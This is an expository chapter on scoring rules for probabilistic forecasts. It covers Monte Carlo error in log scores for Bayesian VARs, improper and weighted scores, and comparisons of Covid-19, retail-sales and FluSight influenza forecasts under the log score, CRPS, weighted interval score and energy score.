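Much of the noise came from the third quarter of 1980. The Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, was fighting inflation with very tight monetary policy, but that summer the federal funds rate was far below the model's forecast. With Gaussian errors, the outcome lies extremely far into the tail of the forecast distribution.

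Raising the number of draws to 20,000 helped only a little. Random variation in the draws for that one quarter could still change the total score by 4 to 5 units from run to run, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 55 to 150. Statisticians commonly call a Bayes factor of that size strong evidence for one model over another.

### Why the usual estimate fails in the tail

For a single draw of the parameters, the Gaussian density at the outcome is proportional to $e^{-q/2}$, where $q$ is the outcome's squared Mahalanobis distance from the forecast made with those parameters. In an ordinary quarter, $q$ might be 2 under one draw and 4 under another, so the densities differ by a factor of 2.7. For an outcome far in the tail, $q$ might be 80 under one draw and 90 under another, so the densities differ by a factor of about 150. A few draws then account for nearly all of the average density,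 and these draws change when the simulation is rerun with new random numbers.

The estimate is also biased. The averaged density $\hat p$ equals the true forecast density $p$ on average, but its logarithm does not equal $\log p$ on average. For small errors,

$$\log \hat p \approx \log p + \frac{\hat p - p}{p} - \frac{(\hat p - p)^2}{2p^2}.$$

The middle term averages zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Bias}(\log \hat p) \approx -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\log \hat p) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}.$$

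The log score is minus this logarithm, so the estimated score is too high on average and the model looks worse than it is. An outlier makes $p$ tiny and the densities very uneven, which increases both the bias and the variance.

Gustafsson and Villani work out the bias for a simpler Gaussian model in which only the mean is unknown. With $K$ series, $M$ independent draws and a posterior covariance of $c\Sigma$ for the mean,

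$$\mathrm{Bias} \approx -\frac{1}{2M}\left[\left(1+\frac{c^2}{1+2c}\right)^{K/2}\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,q}{(1+c)(1+2c)}\right) - 1\right].$$

Here $q$ measures the distance from the posterior mean, and $c$ shrinks as the data accumulate. The bias grows exponentially with $q$. With three series, 5,000 draws and $c = 0.1$, the estimate has a bias of about 0.00003 for an ordinary outcome with $q = 3$, but for an outlier with $q = 90$ it has a bias of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.43. If $c$ doubles to 0.2, the formula gives a bias of 4.7 for the same outlier. The formula is an approximation for small errors, so this figure is not accurate, but the estimate is clearly unusable.

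The problem is worse when the covariance matrix is unknown. In a simple Gaussian model with unknown mean and covariance, the exact forecast is a Student t distribution, which is again a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. The widest Gaussians are so rare that a few thousand draws usually miss them. As a result, the simulated forecast's tails are too thin even when the exact forecast's tails are not.

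### Scoring the whole test period at once

The alternative estimator avoids evaluating quarters one at a time. A model's marginal likelihood is the density it gives to a whole stretch of data before seeing any of it. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\mathrm{LogS}_{\text{total}} = \log p(y_{1:t_0}) - \log p(y_{1:T}).$$

The analyst needs only two marginal likelihoods, one for the training data and one for the full data, instead of 200 separate simulations. To estimate them, Gustafsson and Villani use a method by the statistician Siddhartha Chib, which rearranges Bayes' rule:

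$$p(y_{1:t}) = \frac{p(y_{1:t} \mid \theta^*)\, p(\theta^*)}{p(\theta^* \mid y_{1:t})}.$$

This identity holds for any parameter value $\theta^*$, so the analyst picks one near the centre of the posterior. The outlier's density appears only in the likelihood $p(y_{1:t} \mid \theta^*)$, which has an exact formula. Simulation is needed only to estimate the posterior density at $\theta^*$, where draws are plentiful.

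For a single quarter with no outlier, the method is noisier than the usual estimator because it subtracts two quantities that each contain simulation error. It also depends on an accurate marginal likelihood, which is hard to compute for very large models.

Simulation noise can also change which of two models scores better. Gustafsson and Villani compared two regressions that predict finishing times in 35 Scottish hill races and differ only in their priors. The exact scores are available for this example. When they used the usual estimator for the outliers, the two models' estimated scores overlapped across 400 runs, so the ranking could depend on the random seed. When they used the marginal-likelihood estimator instead, the scores were clearly separate.

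### The true penalty and the error in measuring it

The third quarter of 1980 raises two separate problems. First, the Gaussian model gave a tiny density to what happened, so its true log score for that quarter is very high, for the reasons shown in the ten-town example. Better computation does not reduce this penalty. Second, estimating the penalty by simulation introduces Monte Carlo error. More draws reduce this error, and once the number of draws $M$ is large enough, the bias falls in proportion to $1/M$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. A better estimator almost eliminates the error.

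Both problems arise in the tails and tend to make a thin-tailed model look bad, so one run is not enough to tell them apart. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers can help, because the true penalty is the same every time. But the results can be stable and still inaccurate, because all the runs may miss the same rare draws.

Student t errors reduce both problems. Gustafsson and Villani refitted their model with t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, which put enough probability in the tail to make the 1980 outcome much less surprising. The t density is also less sensitive to the parameters. Between $q = 80$ and $q = 90$, a t density for three series changes by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 150 for the Gaussian. Over 50 runs with t errors, the total score averaged 921.3 (standard deviation 0.54) with the usual estimator and 921.2 (standard deviation 0.14) with the estimator based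 on Chib's method.

Changing the errors changes the model, though, while changing the estimator only makes the same model's score more accurate. To show that the t model forecasts better, an economist still needs an accurate score for the Gaussian model, including its score for 1980.

### Crisis quarters in recent comparisons

Gustafsson and Villani ended their data in 2019 to avoid the extreme movements of the pandemic. When economists include 2020, a few quarters often dominate the log score.

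*Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (Huber and Koop, 2023) replaces Gaussian errors with a mixture of Gaussians. In a version fitted to seven US series, one component accounts for most quarters. A more volatile component becomes likely in the early 1970s, around 1980 and during the financial crisis, and two others appear only during the pandemic.

The comparison uses joint log scores for forecasts of inflation, GDP growth and unemployment from 1977 to early 2022. The benchmark is a 28-variable model with Gaussian errors whose variance changes over time. Mixture models with 4, 7 and 28 variables all beat it over the full period, and the seven-variable model does best. The gains come largely from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods only the four-variable model beats the benchmark, and its advantage may be due to its smaller size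 rather than its error distribution.

Comparing models of the same size isolates the effect of the error distribution. In seven-variable models with changing variance, mixture errors improve the one-quarter-ahead log score by an average of 1.24 a quarter for unemployment and 0.04 for inflation, but worsen it by 0.24 for GDP growth.

For unemployment, Huber and Koop's quantile scores give the opposite ranking. A quantile score evaluates one point of the forecast distribution, such as the level that unemployment has a 10% chance of falling below, and its penalty grows only in proportion to the distance between that point and the outcome. The CRPS is twice the average of the quantile scores over all levels. Relative to the benchmark, the mixture model's score is 46% worse at the 10% level and 15% worse at the 90% level, while the Gaussian model's is 6% better at the 10% level and about equal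 at the 90% level. A plausible explanation is that the mixture avoids very large log-score penalties in a few quarters but places its quantiles less accurately in many others.

An even larger disagreement appears in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025). In the paper's full model, the volatility and skewness of the shocks change over time and affect the economy. The paper compares it with a model that leaves out this feedback and with one that leaves out skewness. The log score and CRPS it uses both give extra weight to the tails, and each covers one variable at a time. In the table of results for output, a positive log-score lead or a CRPS ratio below 1 favours the full model.

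| Comparison | Total log-score lead | Lead from 2020Q1 to 2021Q2 | Lead from all other quarters | CRPS ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, against no feedback | +1,085.0 | +1,108.2 | −23.2 | 1.012 |
| US, against no skewness | −4,577.3 | −4,530.3 | −47.0 | 1.052 |
| UK, against no feedback | +490.0 | +287.0 | +203.0 | 0.964 |
| UK, against no skewness | −4,781.9 | −4,710.2 | −71.7 | 0.979 |

In the first row, the full model is ahead on the log score only because of the six pandemic quarters. Without them it is slightly behind, as it is on the CRPS over all quarters. In the last row, the full model is far behind on the log score but 2% ahead on the CRPS, and the two scores still disagree when the pandemic quarters are removed.

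The log-score gaps against the model without skewness are around 900 units per pandemic quarter, so one density is about $e^{900}$ times the other. If the densities came from simulation, Monte Carlo error could account for a large part of these gaps, and only their direction deserves much trust.

For real data, Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, use the energy score for joint forecasts and the CRPS for single variables instead of the log score, which they note is more sensitive to outliers such as the pandemic. Their model adds a few nonlinear components to a 22-variable vector autoregression. Over 2002 to 2023, its energy score is better than the linear model's by about 1% at a horizon of one quarter and by 9 to 13% at horizons of one to three years.

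The pandemic still affects the comparison when the energy score is used. With eight nonlinear components, the one-quarter-ahead score is 13% better than the linear model's in 2002–2007 and 4% better in 2008–2019, but 6% worse in 2020–2023. Over the full period it is only 1% better, although the last subperiod contains 16 of the 88 quarters. If average scores were similar in the first two subperiods, those 16 quarters must account for nearly half of the linear model's total energy score. A model based on Gaussian processes, another flexible way to fit nonlinear relationships, is 2% worse than the linear model over the full period but the best of all the models in 2020–2023.

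The preference for less sensitive scores also appears in work on data from before the pandemic. In *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025) evaluate forecasts from 1980 to 2013, a period that includes Volcker's disinflation. They choose the CRPS because it is less sensitive to outliers and rewards forecasts that come close to the outcome. In their model, a few common factors drive all the changes in the parameters. Its point forecasts are significantly better for inflation than those of a standard model whose parameters drift independently, but somewhat worse for the federal funds rate.

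### Trimming and the forecaster's dilemma

Another option is to keep the log score but leave extreme periods out of the evaluation. Gustafsson and Villani show that this is easy with marginal likelihoods. The analyst calculates the score of each excluded period as the difference between two log marginal likelihoods and subtracts it from the total.

Trimming the score removes the quarters that test how well a model forecasts the risk of a severe recession, and a central bank consults the whole forecast distribution, not just its centre, partly to learn that risk. The case for trimming is that nobody expects a model of inflation and interest rates to predict a pandemic, and that a ranking that depends on six quarters is a poor guide to how the models perform in the other four decades.

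Trimming can also reward dishonest forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the opposite practice, judging forecasters only on extreme events, has the same problem. They cite press coverage after the 2008 financial crisis, which celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a signal and random noise. The perfect forecaster knows the signal and the distribution of the noise. The unconditional forecaster ignores the signal but knows how outcomes are distributed overall. The extremist knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it, a large error when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

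| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% only | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes, but has the best log score and the best CRPS when only the highest 5% of outcomes count. Switching from the log score to the CRPS therefore does not solve the problem. A forecaster who expects this kind of evaluation faces a dilemma, because exaggerating earns a better score than being honest.

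The reason is that multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that varies with the outcome makes it improper. For the log score and a true density $g$, the expected weighted score is

$$-\int w(y)\,g(y)\log f(y)\,dy,$$

and the forecast density that minimises it is proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$ instead of $g(y)$. If the weight is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest, the best strategy is to predict an extreme outcome every time.

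Trimming reverses these weights, so the best strategy is to give extreme outcomes no probability. In the ten-town example, suppose an evaluator discards the 2% of days with $q$ above 40. A forecaster who gives those days zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the others proportionally then scores 0.02 better than the true distribution on every remaining day.

The same result applies to tail-weighted log scores. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2007 test by Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini that multiplies the log score by a weight depending on the outcome. Any score built this way is improper, which is another reason to be cautious about the log-score gaps that Ferreira and colleagues report.

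An evaluator can safely exclude a quarter if the decision uses only information the forecasters had when they made their forecasts. For example, the evaluator could drop every quarter that follows a published fall in output of more than 5%. This gives forecasters no reason to distort their probabilities, because the outcome they are forecasting cannot affect whether the quarter counts. Such a rule can remove the later quarters of a crisis but not a sudden first shock.

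Lerch and colleagues also show the effect on real forecasts of US GDP growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, an autoregression (a model that predicts a series from its own past) with changing coefficients and volatility scores best under the log score and the CRPS. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler autoregression with fixed parameters scores best for GDP. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the model that is best overall has a log score of 3.32 in those quarters, the worst of the four models, compared with 2.01 for the simpler one. When only the highest inflation readings are evaluated, a vector autoregression scores best in three of four comparisons, and all four models appear to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

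### Limiting the influence of extremes with a proper score

Some weighted scores remain proper. The censored likelihood score, which Lerch and colleagues describe as a way to emphasise extremes, can also limit their influence. The analyst first defines a region of ordinary outcomes. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CSL}(F, y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is ordinary,} \\ -\log P_F(\text{extreme}) & \text{if } y \text{ is extreme,} \end{cases}$$

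where $P_F(\text{extreme})$ is the total probability that the forecast gives to the extreme region. On an extreme day, the forecaster answers for how likely an extreme outcome was, but not for the density at the exact point. In the ten-town example, with $q$ above 40 counting as extreme, the Gaussian's loss to the t forecast on a day with $q = 90$ falls from 24.1 to 7.1. The score still penalises a forecaster who calls such days impossible.

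Weighted scores can be misleading in small samples. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the data had a heavy right tail and the weighted scores emphasised that tail. With 100 observations and a very high threshold, often no outcome exceeded the threshold, and the forecast with the lighter tail then scored better even though it was worse.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of testing, supports using the unweighted log score when one of two forecasts is the true distribution. In that case, no test distinguishes the forecasts more reliably than one based on the ratio of their likelihoods, and a Diebold–Mariano test that uses the log score comes close to this ideal. The lemma does not apply when both forecasts are wrong, as they are in macroeconomics. Both were wrong in the same heavy-tailed simulation, and the test using the unweighted CRPS identified the better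 one more often than the test using the log score.

For macroeconomic forecasts, changing the score is easier to defend than trimming, because every quarter still counts and an honest forecast remains the best strategy. However, the CRPS for single variables ignores the dependence between series, and the energy score's sensitivity to that dependence needs to be checked separately. An economist who keeps the log score can plot the cumulative difference between two models over time, as Huber and Koop do, to show which quarters decide the ranking. It is also useful to report a total without the crisis quarters, but the ranking should come from the full sample.

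## Covid-19 and retail sales: the same forecasters ranked by two scores

Large forecasting projects allow a broader test of scoring rules than comparing a few macroeconomic models, because many teams forecast the same outcomes thousands of times. Buchweitz and colleagues used two such projects to study whether a score favours forecasts that are too wide or too narrow.

The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from dozens of teams, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used them to inform policy. The study covers the Hub's forecasts of weekly deaths in each US state, made one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. In the M5 Uncertainty Competition, almost 900 teams forecast retail sales for many products and levels of aggregation.

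Teams in both projects submitted quantiles instead of full distributions. The log score needs a density, so Buchweitz and colleagues built one from each set of quantiles, with straight segments between the quantiles and exponential tails beyond the outermost ones. If an outcome fell outside the range of a team's quantiles, the team's log score depended on a tail the researchers had chosen. For the Covid data, they also discarded forecasts in which neighbouring quantiles were equal. This probably removed many forecasts for small states, where several quantiles can all be zero deaths.

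For each state, date and horizon, they ranked the teams by log score and again by CRPS, divided each rank by the number of teams, and averaged the results. Averaging ranks limits the effect of outliers, because a team with a terrible log score one week can rank no lower than last that week. A few extreme weeks therefore cannot determine the overall ranking the way the pandemic quarters determined some macroeconomic comparisons.

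### Which scale errors each score prefers

An earlier example compared two normal forecasts, one too wide and one too narrow by the same factor. Buchweitz and colleagues prove, for other distributions as well, which of these errors gets the better expected score, provided the forecasts have the correct shape.

| Score | Preferred error |
|---|---|
| CRPS and energy score | Too narrow |
| Dawid–Sebastiani and quadratic scores | Too wide |
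| Spherical score | Neither |
| Log score | Too wide for most families of distributions, but not all |

The proof for the CRPS is short. Let $G$ be the true distribution of $Y$, and $G_\sigma$ the distribution of $\sigma Y$. The CRPS divergence stays the same when the forecast and the truth trade places, and stretching both distributions by $\sigma$ multiplies it by $\sigma$. Therefore

$$d(G_\sigma, G) = d(G, G_\sigma) = \sigma\, d(G_{1/\sigma}, G).$$

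A forecast that is twice as wide as it should be has exactly twice the divergence of one that is half as wide as it should be, whatever the shape of the distribution. The same holds for the usual energy score. For the quadratic score of a single quantity, stretching both distributions by a factor $\sigma$ divides the divergence by $\sigma$, so the wider forecast scores better.

This argument fails for the log score because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric. Whether the log score favors forecasts that are too wide or too narrow depends on the family of distributions. It favors forecasts that are too wide for the normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma families, and ones that are too narrow for the inverse gamma family. It favors neither for the Cauchy family.

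The inverse gamma is an exception because the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not change when both distributions undergo the same one-to-one transformation. The reciprocal of an inverse gamma variable is a gamma variable, and doubling the scale of one halves the scale of the other, so the preference flips.

For a Gaussian forecast whose variance is $v$ times the true variance, the expected log score is worse than the true distribution's by $\tfrac12(\log v + 1/v - 1)$. The table shows this difference for one quantity and for ten independent quantities whose variances are all wrong by the same factor.

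| Error | Log score, one quantity | CRPS, one quantity | Log score, ten quantities | Energy score, ten quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance doubled | 0.097 | 0.020 | 0.97 | 0.077 |
| Variance halved | 0.153 | 0.014 | 1.53 | 0.054 |

The log-score penalties for independent quantities add up, so they are ten times as large for ten quantities as for one, while the energy-score penalties are only 3.9 times as large. The true distribution's energy score grows by the same factor of 3.9, so doubling the variance worsens the energy score by 3.5% and halving the variance worsens it by 2.5%, whether there is one quantity or ten.

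When the true spread is uncertain, a forecaster can't tell from these preferences whether to widen or narrow the forecast. Suppose next month's variance is equally likely to be double or half its historical value. Under the log score, the best Gaussian forecast uses the average of the two possible variances, 1.25 times the historical one. Buchweitz and colleagues show that for exponential distributions the forecaster should also widen the forecast under the CRPS, even though the CRPS prefers narrow forecasts when the truth is fixed. The CRPS penalizes errors more in volatile periods, so a wider forecast does better on average. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster should narrow the forecast instead.

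### The two rankings

Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten teams that had done best in an earlier evaluation of the Covid-19 Forecast Hub.

| Team | Rank by log score | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
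| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

When the ranking switches from the log score to the CRPS, the four teams with the widest forecasts fall two places on average and none rises, while the four with the narrowest forecasts rise 1.75 places on average and none falls. The largest moves are four places. OliverWyman-Navigator, in the widest group, falls from fourth to eighth, and SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, in the narrowest group, rises from sixth to second.

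The same pattern appears among the 50 M5 teams whose forecasts the organisers published. Teams with wide forecasts rank higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the reverse is true for teams with narrow forecasts. The organisers had picked these 50 by a weighted quantile score, which is closely related to the CRPS, so the comparison leaves out any team that did well only under the log score.

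Neither ranking tests the theorems directly, because the theorems concern expected scores and the rankings are based on average ranks. A forecast can have the worse expected score and still win most of the time. In the Gaussian example, the forecast with half the true variance beats the one with double the true variance 66% of the time under the log score and 60% under the CRPS. Average ranks would therefore put the narrow forecast first under both scores, by a wider margin under the log score. With larger errors, the margin is wider under the CRPS. If the standard deviations are wrong by a factor of 3, the narrow forecast wins 52% of the time under the log score and 70% under the CRPS.

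Two other experiments by Buchweitz and colleagues use average scores or divergences and give more direct support. In one, they standardised the death counts, shifted and stretched every Covid forecast to a chosen mean and spread, and averaged the scores. Forecasts that were too wide again did better under the log score than forecasts that were too narrow, while the CRPS gave the opposite ranking. Forecasts that were too low also did better under the log score than forecasts that were too high by the same amount. Death forecasts usually have a long right tail and a steep left side, so if a forecast is too high, many outcomes land on the steep side, where the forecast density is very low.

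The other experiment compared simulations of summer temperature extremes from 30 climate models with observations at 3,055 places. The researchers first corrected each forecast's mean. They then replaced forecasts that were too wide with ones that were too narrow by the same factor, which improved the average CRPS divergence for all 30 models. Replacing forecasts that were too narrow with ones that were too wide by the same factor improved the average Kullback–Leibler divergence for all 30.

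### What carries over to joint forecasts

The Covid and M5 rankings average scores that are each computed for a single quantity. A team could therefore have treated deaths in New York and New Jersey as independent without hurting its score in either ranking. It is also impossible to work out from these data how the teams would rank on joint forecasts, because separate quantiles for each state and week contain no information about dependence.

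The theorem on the energy score covers joint forecasts as long as a single factor scales every quantity. The Gaussian log-score penalties also apply in that case, even if the quantities are correlated.

Errors in dependence are different because they usually make a forecast too wide in one direction and too narrow in another. If the temperatures of the two towns have a correlation of 0.8, a forecast that treats them as independent gives their sum 56% of its true variance and their difference five times its true variance. The log score penalty is 0.11 for the sum and 0.40 for the difference, or 0.51 in total. The theorems do not cover this mixture of errors, and how strongly the energy score reacts to wrong dependence is a separate question.

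### Binned forecasts in the FluSight contests

Epidemiologists had been arguing about scores for several years before the pandemic. The CDC has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight since the 2013/14 season. In its early years, teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead, as well as the start, timing and height of the seasonal peak. They assigned a probability to each of a set of bins. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the bins were one week wide for timing and mostly 0.1 percentage points wide for illness.

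The log score is easy to compute from bins, but it gives no credit for a near miss. With such narrow bins, a forecast that is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point can score as badly as one wrong by five points. The CDC also revises its illness data after publication, which can move the outcome into a neighbouring bin.

The organisers therefore gave credit for probability in nearby bins. If $p_i$ is the probability of bin $i$ and the outcome falls in bin $y$, the multibin log score is

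$$\mathrm{MB}(F, y) = -\log\sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{y+i}.$$

An early version of the rule, in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, counts one bin on each side of the observed one. In its example, a forecast gives probabilities of 20%, 30% and 10% to weeks 44, 45 and 46, and the season starts in week 45. These add up to 60%, so the score is 0.51, compared with 1.20 under the ordinary log score. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes the same rule for that season. For the 2016–17 to 2018–19 seasons, the organisers counted five bins on each side for illness percentages.

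The multibin score is improper. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, explains why by rewriting it as an ordinary log score. Let $\tilde F$ be a blurred version of the forecast, in which the probability of each bin is the average over that bin and its $d$ neighbours on each side. Then, leaving aside the ends of the range,

$$\mathrm{MB}(F, y) = \mathrm{LogS}(\tilde F, y) - \log(2d+1).$$

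The scoring blurs every forecast, so a forecaster does best by submitting one that is too sharp and that blurring brings close to their actual belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks the flu season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5. With $d = 1$, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.27, while putting all the probability on week 4 gives a perfect score of 0 whichever of the three weeks is the peak.

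The best submission can even give the highest probability to a week the forecaster doesn't think is most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster believes week 2 has a 60% chance of being the peak, with smaller chances for weeks 3 to 6. The best strategy is to submit about 91% for week 3, 9% for week 5 and nothing for week 2, which improves the expected score from 0.42 to 0.26.

To see whether this mattered in practice, Bracher took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted for 2016/17 and computed the version of each that would be expected to score best if the original were correct. The altered forecasts had better average scores against the real outcomes on all seven targets, by 0.03 to 0.11. The largest improvement was for illness one week ahead, where the score fell from 0.30 to 0.19. Many of the altered forecasts were rows of spikes separated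 by gaps, which would be of little use to a health department.

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But teams often tune their models to the contest's score, which could produce the same distortions without anyone noticing. Bracher recommended the ordinary log score, reported alongside measures that are easier for public health officials to understand. Nicholas Reich's group, which had already acknowledged that the multibin score was improper, replied with a letter about making scores interpretable for public health.

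FluSight switched to the ordinary single-bin log score for the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply to it. The switch restored the incentive to report honest forecasts, but near misses no longer earned credit, and small data revisions could again affect a team's score.

The multibin score was appealing partly because it resembled a measure of accuracy. The ordinary log score also has a simple interpretation when converted back to a probability. The result is the geometric average of the probabilities that the forecaster assigned to what happened, as *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains. An average score of 1.6, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 20%. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza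 Forecasting* (2026) uses this measure for the seasons up to 2019/20.

The score was still improper in one way, because FluSight capped the penalty at 10 so that a forecast that gave the outcome no probability would not receive an infinite score. Reporting zero for a bin with a small true probability $p$ adds $10p$ to the expected penalty, but moving that probability to the other bins reduces it by about $p$. Reporting $p$ honestly adds $-p\log p$. A forecaster therefore benefits from reporting zero for any bin with less than about a 1 in 8,100 chance. The benefit is tiny, but the cap weakens the log score's main safeguard against calling rare events impossible.

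### The weighted interval score

Bins were impractical for Covid-19 because weekly deaths ranged from a handful in one state to thousands nationally, and nobody knew in advance how high they would go. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub instead asked teams for 23 quantiles, which work on any scale. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to score these quantile forecasts.

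The 23 quantiles give a median $m$ and $K = 11$ central prediction intervals. The interval from $l_k$ to $u_k$ should contain the outcome with probability $1 - \alpha_k$. The weighted interval score is

$$\mathrm{WIS}(F, y) = \frac{1}{K + \frac12}\left[\tfrac12|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}(u_k - l_k) + \mathrm{dist}_k(y)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{dist}_k(y)$ is the distance from the outcome to the interval, or zero if the outcome falls inside it. Suppose a team's 80% interval for deaths runs from 100 to 200, and 230 people die. The interval adds 10 to the sum for its width and 30 for the miss.

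The weighted interval score is proper and approximates the CRPS. It is measured in deaths and is the sum of three penalties, for interval width, for predicting too few deaths and for predicting too many. It also requires no decision about tails, unlike the log scores that Buchweitz and colleagues computed from the same data.

A drawback of the weighted interval score is that it is lenient when a forecast fails badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a week with 190 deaths, far more than either forecast suggested. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. F gave 190 deaths a slightly higher probability, so it has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69. G's quantiles are closer to 190, so it has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 in the revised figures from *Correction* (Bracher,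 Ray and colleagues, 2022).

Once deaths exceed a forecast's highest quantile, each additional death adds exactly 1 to the score, however improbable it was under the forecast. The score also ignores how a team spreads the 1% of probability beyond its 99% quantile. That may be acceptable for routine planning, but it is a weakness if a hospital wants to know the risk of running out of beds. Bracher and colleagues accept that the CRPS can seem too lenient in some settings.

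FluSight adopted the weighted interval score when it switched from forecasting flu-like illness to forecasting hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second. For 2023–24, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* relied mainly on each model's weighted interval score relative to the baseline. The combined FluSight forecast did better than 27 of 28 models by that measure.

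### Scoring on a log scale

Scores measured in deaths or hospital admissions give the most weight to large places and epidemic peaks. Suppose one team forecasts a large state better and another forecasts a small state better, by the same relative margin. If deaths in the large state vary ten times as much, the CRPS gives ten times as much weight to the errors there, and the first team scores better overall. Buchweitz and colleagues use a similar example to show that the two teams would tie under the log score.

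The same weighting complicates comparisons when teams skip some forecasts. Under the CRPS, a team can improve its average by skipping places and weeks with many deaths. In an earlier evaluation of Covid death forecasts, only 28 of the 71 teams submitted complete forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks.

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) propose taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS or weighted interval score. Because epidemics tend to grow exponentially, this amounts to scoring the forecast growth rate. Suppose 200 people die in a week. A forecast of 400 is off by 200 deaths and a forecast of 100 is off by 100, but both are off by a factor of 2, so both errors are 0.69 on the log scale.

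In data from the European Covid-19 Forecast Hub, the transformation changed the models' rankings. It penalized models more for missing the start of a new wave and less for failing to predict the fall after a peak.

The score stays proper if the analyst transforms the forecasts and observations before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the score itself makes it improper and rewards overconfidence. The choice of scale does not affect rankings by the ordinary log score, because the transformation multiplies every forecast's density at the outcome by the same factor.

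Scoring on the log scale loses the extra weight that the original scale gives to outbreaks that affect the most people. Zero also has no logarithm, so analysts usually add 1 to every number first. A forecast of 0 deaths when 3 people die then gets the same penalty as a forecast of 999 when 3,999 die. Bosse and colleagues recommend using the log scale alongside scores on the original scale. *Near-term forecasting of Covid-19 cases and hospitalisations in Aotearoa New Zealand* applies the CRPS to logarithms in this way, partly because case numbers and hospitalisations differ so much in size.

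### Energy scores for epidemic curves and virus variants

The weighted interval score is computed for each week separately, so it does not measure whether a model's simulated epidemics are realistic. Suppose each simulation from one model has a single sharp peak, with a date that varies between simulations, while a second model draws each week's admissions independently from the first model's distribution for that week. The two models have the same weekly quantiles and therefore the same weighted interval score, but their forecasts for the season's total or its highest week can be very different.

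Bay, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, treat each simulated epidemic as one point with a coordinate for each week, so one energy score covers the whole curve. They apply the score to projections of the 2023–24 flu season from the Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects projections made under shared assumptions, and compare the results with those from the weighted interval score.

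The energy score requires teams to submit whole simulated curves, not just quantiles. Its single number does not show which weeks a model got wrong, and weeks with many admissions dominate it unless the analyst rescales the data. The theorem on scale errors implies that the energy score, like the CRPS, penalizes forecasts less for being too narrow than for being too wide.

Forecasts of virus variants' shares are joint forecasts because the shares must add up to 100%. In *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that share information between US states, and a baseline that makes the same prediction for every state. For each of 106 weeks from August 2022 to August 2024, the models estimated the daily shares of up to ten groups of variants, from a month before the forecast date to ten days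 after it. Even the recent past was uncertain because laboratories often take weeks to report results.

MacArthur and colleagues computed one energy score for each state and day and averaged the results, as the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub does. The score therefore covers all variants jointly, but not the dependence between states or between days. The 12 models did better than the baseline overall, with the largest gains in states with plenty of data. No single model was best on every measure, and simpler models did better in states with little data.

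The researchers scored counts of sequenced samples instead of shares, which again gives more weight to places and periods with more data. US laboratories reported about 2,900 sequences a day in 2022 but only about 265 in 2024. With ordinary distances, the same large error in the shares would therefore count about eleven times as much in 2022 as in 2024.

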